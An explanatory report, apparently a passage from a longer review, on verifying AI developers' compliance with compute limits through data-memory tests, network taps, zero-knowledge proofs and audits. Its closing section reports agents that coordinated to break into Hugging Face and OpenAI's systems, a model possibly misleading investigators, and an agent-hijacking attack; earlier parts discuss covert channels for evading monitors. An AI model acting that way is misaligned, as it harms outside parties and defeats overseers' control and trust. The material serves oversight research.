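where the error measures how badly the model predicts the text. M rises when the model trains on the passage and then fades. In a genuine record, each portion of data should therefore score highest at the checkpoint saved immediately after it.

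Choi and her co-authors trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. They also tested Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the order of the training data, in sizes up to 1 billion parameters. Both showed the pattern, and it was clearer in larger models. The researchers then simulated several ways of cheating:

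- **Joining two runs.** They switched from one run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped abruptly, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the data that the model had supposedly read before the join.
- **Inventing checkpoints.** They smoothed over a jump with artificial checkpoints. These looked normal on the usual measure of error but failed the memory test, even with only 1% of the data.
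- **Skipping data.** They left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in one stretch. The test estimates the most that a developer could have skipped, and it consistently told honest stretches from those with even 5% missing.
- **Adding secret data.** The memory test found nothing, because a verifier cannot test for passages it doesn't know about. But adding 50% more web text, or 5% more text from a collection of computer code, moved the weights unusually far, which would give a verifier a reason to retrain that stretch.

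To stop a developer from substituting another dataset afterwards, the procedure hashes the data and uses the hash to set both the starting weights and the order of training. Changing one character of the data would produce a completely different order, which would not match the checkpoints.

With 1% of the data, these tests use 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. For the training run in the example, that is about 9.4 × 10^23 operations, three times the amount used to train GPT-3.

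Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss a modest amount of secret data in a few stretches. A developer that spread 3 billion tokens of cyberattack code thinly through the example's 30 trillion would very probably escape detection. The method is therefore better at exposing a largely false record than at enforcing a ban on particular material. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and the largest model tested was 400 times smaller than the example's.

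In these experiments, the verifier had full access to the training data, weights and code, which the procedure requires. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep this material secure. They leave confidentiality to future work, but suggest that the developer could disclose only hashes at first and then supply the files on a secure cluster. A domestic regulator with a duty of confidentiality could use the method unchanged. Rival states would have to run it inside a facility from which neither could copy the files.

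### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Cankaya's 2026 design is meant for rival states, on the assumption that neither will trust a chip the other has made. It therefore uses network taps to collect evidence from the cables, without special firmware. Taps are an established technology, and Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 of them to record traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt.

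Cankaya explains the design by following a single request to a finished model. Suppose a customer asks the model to summarise a contract.

1. The request enters a group of servers over a monitored cable, and the summary leaves over the same cable. The tap copies both as part of a continuous stream, along with file transfers and engineers' commands.
2. The tap hashes the stream in blocks without interpreting it. It adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.
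3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre. The developer's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light, and forwards the hashes in batches or at random intervals. Glass splitters give both sides the same copy.
4. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It stores the traffic with a manifest, a list of what it claims each block contains.
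5. Weeks later, the verifier happens to draw the block with the contract. It sends that block's hash over a one-way link into the secure evaluation environment, a small isolated facility inside the developer's data centre.
6. The developer loads the block, the manifest entry, the model and the details needed to repeat the calculation. At least three computers receive identical copies: one that the developer trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each confirms that the block matches its hash.
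7. Each computer has the summary calculated again, then checks whether the work followed the rules, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.
8. The computers compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. A pass contains just the hash that the verifier asked about. A failure can also identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

The computers that compare results have to be simple enough to secure, which makes them too slow to run a large model. Cankaya proposes that they send the calculation to ordinary AI chips but withhold the developer's claimed result. A compromised chip would then have no result to copy and could match it only by doing the calculation.

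At the end, the verifier has hashes and a verdict. The contract, the summary and the model never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Each side has to trust its own computer and a few parts that have no electronics and that both sides can inspect, such as the splitters, which are fused strands of glass. Both sides also depend on guards, cameras and random inspections to stop anyone from swapping the equipment.

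Step 7 works best for questions with an exact answer, such as whether a model is on a list. Deciding whether a model's output formed part of a covert influence campaign takes judgement, and Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors for such questions. Commenters on Cankaya's draft objected that these inspectors would raise many false alarms, which a cheat could use to explain away a real violation.

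### What changes when the work is training

A few hundred chips can answer requests independently, so taps around each group are enough. But in training, thousands of chips constantly exchange adjustments to the weights. Cankaya suggests that the monitored boundary could enclose the whole cluster (20,000 chips in the example), or that taps could record the much heavier traffic between the chips, probably by sampling it at random. If the boundary encloses the cluster but not its storage, the taps would record the training data going in and the checkpoints coming out. The evaluation environment would then have to re-run the training between checkpoints, much as in Shavit's scheme and with a similar amount of computation.

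In the discussion of his draft, Cankaya called verifying training and verifying inference "different beasts". He suggested starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. His design is therefore further from enforcing the example's compute limit than readers might assume from its detail.

Taps also miss work that stays inside the boundary. A group of servers could run a forbidden calculation for weeks and send nothing out until the end. Cankaya proposes wiping the machines' memory from time to time. The verifier fills all of it with random data, then asks for the contents of random locations under a tight deadline. A machine that had kept something else in that space could not respond in time. Wiping a whole group's working memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping its built-in drives would take hours.

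### Costs and prototypes

Cankaya aims to limit costs to 10%, and ideally 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware. If the example's 20,000 chips cost $40,000 each, including servers and cabling, those limits come to $80 million and $8 million. Cankaya has estimated the cost of taps on a data centre's outside connections, but the estimate assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the volume of requests and answers. He lists what this traffic actually consists of as an open question.

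Researchers have built or tested some of the parts. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the calculations of a 4-billion-parameter model, using software that imitates the original chips' arithmetic. A team at Rice University built a programmable network switch that removes hidden messages from the timing and labels of data packets. Cankaya wants fixed circuits instead, which are harder to tamper with, but nobody has yet made them for this purpose.

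Much of the hardware work in 2026 comes from Amodo. Its *Network Traffic Hashing*, a laboratory notebook on designing a device to hash the traffic on a cable, presents hashing as one component alongside memory wipes, recomputation and protection against hidden channels. The company has also run early memory-wiping experiments and is studying whether glass splitters work at the speeds of data-centre cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a complete tap, in which processors that are not mutually trusted check every hash. Cankaya says this design still needs engineering tests and deliberate attempts to break it.

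Cankaya's draft treats a first prototype of the whole system as still to come. *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates parts of such a system in software, cites an Amodo progress report on 17 necessary lines of engineering work. It lists four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. These figures are only a rough guide because they add up to 18, but they suggest that most of the work is behind schedule or has not begun. Interest is growing nonetheless. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss recomputation, sensors and other ways for outsiders to check AI systems without unrestricted access.

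### When a calculation doesn't repeat exactly

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 gives 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of circuits, and a different split can give a slightly different model or answer. Shavit's tolerance, ε, allows for such differences, but a developer could also use it to hide some cheating.

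Cankaya argues that a computation can be repeated exactly if the developer records five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. The developer would also have to avoid operations that add results in whatever order the circuits finish.

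A reader of the draft replied that every part of the software would have to give repeatable results, including outside suppliers' code, and that any update might break this. The reader added that the requirement would burden honest developers too and encourage them to move important work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya answered that the leading programs for running models already give repeatable results under fixed conditions, and that developers want this anyway because it makes training more stable. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, arguing that each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so no spot check could use little compute. But a verifier can start from a stored checkpoint, as Shavit proposes, though the size of the archive is the main difficulty.

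*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a design that does not need exact repetition. The verifier's equipment commits to encrypted traffic, and the developer later has to show that a permitted calculation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for the results of hidden work. If the permitted model gives a token a probability p, that token can carry about −log₂ p unexplained bits. At p = 0.99, a 1,000-token answer leaves room for about 14.5 bits. Cankaya's reference case is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If every answer were that long, the fleet could send out about 31 unexplained gigabytes a day, enough to transfer the example's 800 gigabytes of final weights in under a month. The bound therefore has to be very tight, or the verifier has to add it up over the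 whole fleet.

### Training at several sites

A developer may train one model across several data centres. Another reader asked whether Cankaya's system would have to forbid this, since the links between sites carry enormous amounts of data and might also lead to hidden chips. Cankaya called this a "tricky edge case" but expects future clusters to be large enough to make such training unnecessary. If developers insisted on it, he would treat each site separately and have the verifier sample the links at unpredictable times.

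His forecast may be right about efficiency, but a developer could still spread its training across sites just to escape monitoring. The reader suggested requiring the hashes of data leaving one site to match those of data arriving at the next. This would expose any attempt to feed results from a hidden cluster into the declared run. It would not reveal a copy made along the way, so a hidden cluster could still receive the weights and continue training them separately. Like Shavit's scheme, the design covers only chips that the verifier knows about. Cankaya agrees that tracking chips is essential but leaves it out of his design.

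### What the verifier can still learn

Hashes conceal what the traffic contains but not how much there is. If each hash covered 10 megabytes, the verifier would receive about 480,000 extra hashes each time the example's developer saved a 4.8-terabyte checkpoint across a monitored cable. The verifier could then work out that the model has about 400 billion parameters, a figure the developer wanted to hide. Sending hashes at random intervals blurs the timing but doesn't change the total. The developer could keep the traffic constant by filling quiet periods with dummy data, but it would have to pay for the capacity, and the verifier would need to check the dummy data too.

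If a verifier suspected that the developer had loaded a particular public dataset, it could also hash its own copy in the same way and look for matches. Hashing encrypted traffic would prevent this. The manifest would also reveal information if the developer shared a version of it. Cankaya's example labels some hashes as answers to requests and others as file downloads, which helps the verifier choose useful records but also gives it an outline of the day's work.

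The result can reveal more than it seems to if the verifier chooses the question. Ten yes-or-no answers can narrow a secret setting from 1,024 possible values to one. Cankaya mentions a protocol whose AI inspector may answer only true, false, unsure or error, which is at most two bits per answer, but this limit doesn't help if the verifier can keep asking. The two sides therefore have to approve the programs as well as the answer format. This conflicts with Shavit's suggestion that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, because in Cankaya's design the developer can observe everything the verifier sends in.

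Attackers could also use the equipment to get into the data centre. Taps handle all the traffic on a cable, so in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya argues that they should have no software an attacker could alter. He proposes making them simple enough to inspect physically and running the complicated checks on a separate cluster. The evaluation environment cannot be that simple, because it contains programmable computers that the verifier controls and that handle weights, training data and customers' files.

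The two sides can tolerate very different amounts of leakage. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold hidden channels below about a thousand bits a second to stop a developer from secretly using its own servers. At that rate, sending the example model's weights would take about 200 years. But sending a 32-bit setting would take less than a twentieth of a second, so he regards even a few bits leaking from the evaluation environment to the verifier as potentially serious. The environment might fill only three racks, so the developer can guard it much more closely than a whole data centre.

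### A facility that both sides trust

Shavit's trusted cluster requires chips that both parties accept, and he expects it to be difficult to maintain. Cankaya thinks rival states should give up on the idea. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by his account have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. They built systems that measured a warhead's radiation and gave inspectors only a yes or no, but re-running part of an AI model is a far more complicated task. Other researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding parts or changing its layout, and that even an electron microscope would hardly reveal the sabotage.

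His alternative, the three computers that check each other, protects both sides only if the computers don't share a weakness. They need different suppliers, different designs and mostly different software, yet they have to produce identical answers. Either side could also prevent a clear verdict. A developer that expects to fail, for example, could make its own computer give a different answer, which would trigger an investigation but leave the verifier without the verdict the system was meant to provide.

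Cankaya leaves several practical questions open, including how to install the equipment, how to power it without creating a hidden channel, and which device should feed data to all three computers. He also hasn't settled how many facilities there should be. If each data centre has its own, no records have to leave the site, but every extra facility is another place where secrets could escape. A few shared facilities would be easier to guard, but developers would have to send their weights and data off-site.

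A domestic regulator could avoid most of these difficulties by running one evaluation facility under its own rules, without a third party's computer, as long as developers trusted it to keep their files from competitors. Between rival states, the facility is the hardest part of the design to replace. Cankaya's fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the developer prove the result on its own machines, so no computer under the verifier's control would have to read the records.

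## Proving compliance with cryptography, without showing the records

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Such proofs could replace the secure evaluation environment in Cankaya's design, and a verifier could check them with far less computing power than it would need to repeat the computation.

*JSTprove* (2025), which describes a system for proving the results of machine-learning models, defines three properties that these proofs must have. Completeness means an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing about the prover's private data beyond whether the statement is true.

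### A scheme for nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have tried to apply the idea to physical objects. When a state dismantles warheads under a treaty, inspectors need to confirm that each one is real without learning its design. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed comparing each object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. A source sends neutrons into the object, and detectors behind it count those that pass through.

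The pattern of counts would normally reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with a count that cancels the pattern out. Suppose the reference warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 450 to another. The host preloads them with 700 and 550, so a genuine warhead brings both to about 1,000. The inspectors see a flat image that they could have predicted, so they learn nothing about the design from it. A fake that let 400 neutrons through to the first detector would bring it to 1,100.

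The host might instead try to preload the detectors to suit the fake. It therefore has to prepare two supposedly identical sets, and the inspectors choose at random which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object. A host that tailored one set to a fake would be caught half the time, so five repetitions would have about a 97% chance of exposing it.

The 2014 paper tested the scheme in computer simulations. Two years later, Philippe and colleagues demonstrated it in a laboratory, with metal cubes in place of warheads. Their detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles in a gel and needed no electronics, so neither side had to trust the other's circuits. No arms-control treaty has adopted the method. It also proves only that two objects match, so inspectors need another reason to believe the reference warhead is real, such as having picked it from a deployed missile themselves.

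### A proof that a run stayed under a limit

The hypothetical developer with the 10^26 limit trained a model with N = 400 billion parameters on D = 30 trillion tokens, and wants to prove that 6 × N × D is below 10^26 without revealing N or D. It first commits to both numbers, then has to prove that the limit minus the total, here 2.8 × 10^25, is not negative.

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as hours wrap around on a clock, so a negative number looks like a very large positive one. The developer therefore proves that the difference fits into 87 binary digits, which is enough to write any number up to 10^26. For each hidden digit b, it proves that b × (1 − b) = 0, which holds only if b is 0 or 1. If the run had exceeded the limit, the difference would have wrapped around to a number too large for 87 digits, provided the prime was large enough.

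An ordinary computer can produce this proof almost instantly, but the proof covers only the numbers in the commitment, and the developer could have committed to a smaller model than the one it trained. To rule that out, the developer has to prove that it obtained certain weights by training on certain data in a certain way, which is a much longer statement to prove. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers a method based on decision trees, defines such a proof of training as sound if anyone who can produce a valid one must know a dataset and a model that the stated training procedure derives from it. Proving this for a large language model has so far been impractical.

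### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), began with logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each feature of the data one weight and predicts a yes-or-no outcome. They tested their proof on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The language model in the example has about 400 million times as many weights as this regression model.

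*VeriLoRA* (2025) describes several other steps towards larger models. In VeriML, the developer committed to intermediate states and later proved a random sample of the updates, but this worked only for linear models and shallow networks. With zkDL, Sun and Zhang extended proofs to image-recognition networks with tens of millions of parameters. Abbaszadeh then combined the proofs of successive updates into one short proof. *VeriLoRA* covers a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged, so there is much less computation to prove. Proving one such update on a model with 13 billion parameters took about 250 seconds.

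Proofs of fine-tuning can also show that a developer followed rules about data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the developer uses a forbidden example, skips an update, changes a setting or exceeds a quota for some kind of data. The training examples stay hidden from the verifier, who sees fingerprints of the data, the policy, and the starting and final weights, along with the quotas and confirmation that the developer kept to them.

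Some work called "proof of training" would not help verify compliance with a compute limit, because it certifies a model's score, and two developers could reach the same score with very different amounts of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed language model achieves a stated score, such as a certain prediction error on given text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that the computation needed to certify a score on inputs chosen by an auditor does not depend on the number of training steps. It stays low because the proof skips the training itself.

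Baker and colleagues estimated that proving every operation with existing methods would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, the cluster in the example would need more than 120,000 years to prove its 90-day run. They also expected such a proof to reveal the model's architecture.

### A proposal for frontier training

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that these problems come from how earlier systems worked. They propose proving a random sample of the calculations. Their design covers dense models during pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

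The developer writes a training specification, which precisely describes one update by listing the model's layers and their sizes, the number formats, the order of the data and the messages between chips. The specification stays private. Before training, the developer publishes a single commitment to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer must prove that it ran one complete update on them as specified.

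During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every update, and the developer publishes the hashes as a chain. Network taps independently hash the messages between servers, which ties the published hashes to work the chips did. The auditor can challenge any update after its hashes are published. The developer then reruns the challenged part on its own chips and feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. The program, which both sides can read, checks that the results match the earlier hashes and that randomly chosen entries follow from the specified arithmetic.

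An auditor who checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries in a set of results has only a 10^−20 chance of missing a deviation that affects at least 1% of them. If the deviation affects only 0.01% of the entries, the auditor would miss it about 63% of the time.

The main technical novelty is how the proof handles rounding. Earlier systems converted a model to whole-number arithmetic before the proof, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead break each number into its sign, exponent and remaining digits. To check that 12 × 2.5 = 30, for example, the program writes 12 as 1.5 × 2^3 and 2.5 as 1.25 × 2^1. It confirms that 1.5 × 1.25 = 1.875 and that the exponents add up to 4, which gives 1.875 × 2^4 = 30. It then confirms that the chip rounded each running total according to the standard rules. One multiplication and addition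 takes about 90 elementary checks.

For a compute limit, every proof also carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in update t, where F(t) must not exceed the limit

In the example, each update uses 16 million tokens and about 3.84 × 10^19 operations. The developer could prove about 2.6 million updates before reaching the limit of 10^26 operations, but it needs only about 1.9 million. If it secretly trained on enough extra data to exceed the limit, at least 28% of its updates would use data missing from the original commitment. About 14 random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of exposing it. The auditor could also compare the number of declared updates with the number of exchanges between servers that the taps recorded.

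The proposal makes the running total public, which reveals more than the rule requires. The verifier would learn that the run used 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can infer a model's approximate size from its storage. Together, the two figures would reveal the amount of training data. The developer could avoid this by committing to each total and proving only that it is below the limit.

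### Measured and projected costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the extra cost to the developer at 2% to 10% of the training budget, and expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months. Their cost estimate is for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, but they measured only part of the cost, and on a much smaller model.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making calculations exactly repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% more time per update | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model and eight H100 chips; assumed to hold at 405 billion |
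| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5% to 1.5% | Projected for an improved program; the existing one adds 1.6% to 3.3% |
| Proving one complete training step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips, about $14,000 | Projected from an assumed proving speed |
| A mixed set of about 10,600 challenges | $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Projected |
| Challenges for a compute limit only | $15,000 to $25,000 | Projected |
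| Proof of a language model's backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic | No figure | Nobody has demonstrated one |

Unlike a proof of inference, a proof of training must cover the backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust each weight. The researchers call this the riskiest of 13 open problems, and say they would have to redesign the protocol if proving it turned out to be impossible even for a model with a million parameters. Their estimate for proving a complete step assumes a portion of 2,048 tokens. An update in the example contains about 7,800 such portions, so proving a full update would probably take considerably more computation.

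Large training runs would also face a slowdown that the 7-billion-parameter test avoided. Developers often split each layer of a model among the chips in one server, and in the researchers' tests, existing methods for making communication between those chips repeatable reduced its speed by 64% to 89%. The researchers expect a purpose-built program to remove most of this slowdown, but they haven't built it. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training at several sites, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and are now common among the largest models.

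Exact checking also makes completeness harder to achieve in practice. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at about once per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example's run would contain between 430 and 4,300 such errors, far more than the memory-error studies that Baker and colleagues cite would suggest. An auditor who challenged 500 updates would find at least one error in 11% of honest runs at the lower rate and 68% at the higher. Rerunning the update would not clear the developer, because the wrong result is already in the commitments, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for failed checks.

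The proposal is more convincing as a research plan than as an estimate of when governments could rely on such proofs. If it works, it will remove the need for a shared facility for reading the records, but the taps and the physical security around them will still be necessary.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

Researchers have made more progress with proofs about finished models. On 2 November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic and its academic collaborators released FlashProve, an open-source prototype. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response. It suggests that such proofs could help verify "AI pacing requirements".

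FlashProve proves which model a reply came from, but not how the developer trained that model. A model trained with ten times the permitted computation, or on banned text, would produce equally valid proofs. The method could support a rule that developers may run only approved models, or let outside evaluators confirm that the public is using the version they tested.

The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes. An ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds using 24 threads (parallel streams of work), or 21 seconds using one. On a single H100, the prover handles about 110 tokens a second, so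 each request takes about nine seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

Proving took roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this comparison is with reading a prompt, which is normally faster per token than writing a reply. Even so, proving all 17 billion daily requests to Cankaya's reference fleet would take about 1.8 million H100s at FlashProve's measured speed, if each request had 1,024 tokens. Proving a random 1% would take about 18,000.

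The prototype also works on a whole-number version of the model, whose replies can differ from those of the version providers normally run. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's preferred token at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser test, which would also make cheating easier. According to Infobae, Anthropic acknowledges other limits: the system handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, requires a mixture-of-experts model, and might leak information about the weights through the time it takes to produce a proof.

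FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, so the example's developer would have to reveal its model's size to use it. Within weeks, *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposed a design that also hides the architecture and works with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The software could also contain mistakes. The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove FlashProve's security properties. But, as Help Net Security points out, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

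### Chips that sign for what they ran

Confidential computing is a much faster alternative. A suitable chip isolates a program and its data so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. The chip hashes the program when it loads, then signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and concludes that a genuine chip ran that program. Companies have commercial reasons to use the technology. In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, for example, the stated purpose is to protect model weights and users' data.

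To check the compute limit, the attested program could count a run's operations and release only whether the total stayed below 10^26. The chips would train at close to normal speed, and nobody would have to translate the arithmetic into a mathematical proof. But anyone who holds a chip's secret key can sign a false statement that looks exactly like a true one.

A domestic regulator may trust the manufacturer, particularly if it can inspect the factory and prosecute fraud. Rival states have much less reason to trust it. Nvidia is an American company, so China might fear that the United States could order it to keep copies of the keys. American data centres could then use them to forge attestations of permitted work while training a forbidden model. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Attestation also depends on the chip's physical security, which researchers have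 repeatedly broken.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because its soundness does not depend on who made the chip that computed it. A sabotaged chip could still leak the developer's secrets, but it could not make a false statement pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object to relying on a few manufacturers' private designs for international checks, and estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators. They would still let early users replace the taps with network cards that attest to their own software, but they want physical taps wherever a verifier faces a well-resourced state, which might tamper with a card's software or supply chain.

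### Gaps that cryptography cannot close

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a statement is true, so the wording of the statement determines what a rival learns. A proof that the example's training run used less than 10^26 operations reveals little about the model, but a proof with a limit of 7.3 × 10^25 would reveal the run's total to within about 1%. If the developer also proved that it used no reinforcement learning, competitors would learn something about its methods. The parties therefore have to negotiate each claim as carefully as access to a file.

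A proof also cannot conceal that a run took place. Under the frontier proposal, the example's developer would publish a new set of hashes about every four seconds for 90 days. A rival could see when the run started, how long each update took, and whether hardware failures stopped the run for a day. Publishing the hashes in batches at fixed times would hide some of this, but the verifier would learn of a problem later.

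A proof also doesn't cover chips outside the system, so the verifier still has to search for undeclared clusters. The opening proof in the frontier proposal shows that training began from the committed weights, but not that those weights were new. If they came from an older model, the running total would leave out the operations used to train it. To prevent this, the proof would have to show either that the starting weights were random or that the total was carried over from the earlier run.

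Finally, proving that a developer followed a rule doesn't help if the rule is poorly chosen, such as a compute limit that fails to prevent dangerous capabilities. Rules about content also depend on detecting that content reliably. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let a developer prove that a public classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flagged less than a set share of its training data. The proof will still pass if the classifier misses instructions for a cyberattack, and a developer that can run the classifier beforehand can rewrite the instructions until the classifier misses them.

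## Who sees the data, and how it can reach competitors

Most of the cryptographic and hardware methods are years from use, so for now people have to read whatever a developer discloses. Even once those methods are ready, someone will have to examine the records when a check fails and no machine can explain why. Who employs these people largely determines how much they find and where the information goes next.

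The table compares four possible recipients. Officials, auditors and embedded evaluators mainly serve domestic oversight, while a joint inspectorate would serve an agreement between rival states.

| Recipient | Access it needs | What it is best placed to find | Whose interests it may serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government officials | Records they can demand by law; models before release | Undeclared training; dangers that only people with classified knowledge would recognise | The public's, but also those of the country's military, spies and industry |
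| Outside auditors | Documents, test results and answers to questions | Whether the company's controls work as it claims | Those of the company that chooses and often pays them |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, checkpoints and staff, for weeks or months | Problems that arise during training or internal use | The public's, though they need the company to keep inviting them |
| Joint inspectorate | Sites and sealed records in each member state | Whether both sides are keeping to the same limit | Those of the governments that supply its staff |

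### Officials and outside auditors

A government can look for undisclosed training runs by comparing a developer's records with chip sales, electricity use and cloud providers' accounts. So far, though, American officials have mostly examined models rather than training. In his executive order of June 2026, Donald Trump asked for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

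OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of what government specialists can do with early access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The CAISI team first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. Intelligence services would also value a list of such flaws, and some of these services belong to the same government as the testers.

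Companies choose their own outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The legal-news site Mondaq describes the accord as a one-page voluntary document with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator tests whether it works, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and it does not require publication. An auditor could meet its terms by confirming that a company has a procedure for counting training compute, without checking any of the counts.

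Earlier outside reviews had limited access. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the model and a less restricted version of it, along with the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering), a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its published account. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with such access can find gaps and contradictions in a company's account, but usually has to trust the company for the underlying facts.

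A reviewer can be under pressure from a company even without being paid. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. A reviewer needs that access to do its work, and the company can withdraw it.

### Six days inside OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed public account of outsiders reading a developer's internal records. It describes what two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They were investigating an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) on a set of hacking exercises. The agents found a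 way to communicate, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI gave the team about 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had set up, and eventually about 1,300 full transcripts of the agents' work. The team also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind roughly 95% of the attacking agents, so the team could not query it. The team also could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for each dataset.

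Both sides had agreed beforehand on seven questions, which excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, similar behaviour during training since May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that under METR's fuller proposal for such investigations, investigators would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had caused the problem, and the work could take weeks or months. The August investigation therefore examined the agents' actions in depth but covered very little about how OpenAI had trained them.

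How the team obtained its transcripts also matters for verification. During the first two visits, it worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 using a broader search, and the team substantially revised its report. To test whether this set was complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. If 5% of messages had come from missing agents, a random sample of 100 would have included at least one such message 99.4% of the time.

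The team could not read so much material itself, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. That model belongs to OpenAI, the company under investigation, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found many errors in its work and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An investigator could instead analyse the transcripts with another company's model, but OpenAI would then have to send its records off-site or let a competitor's model run on its premises.

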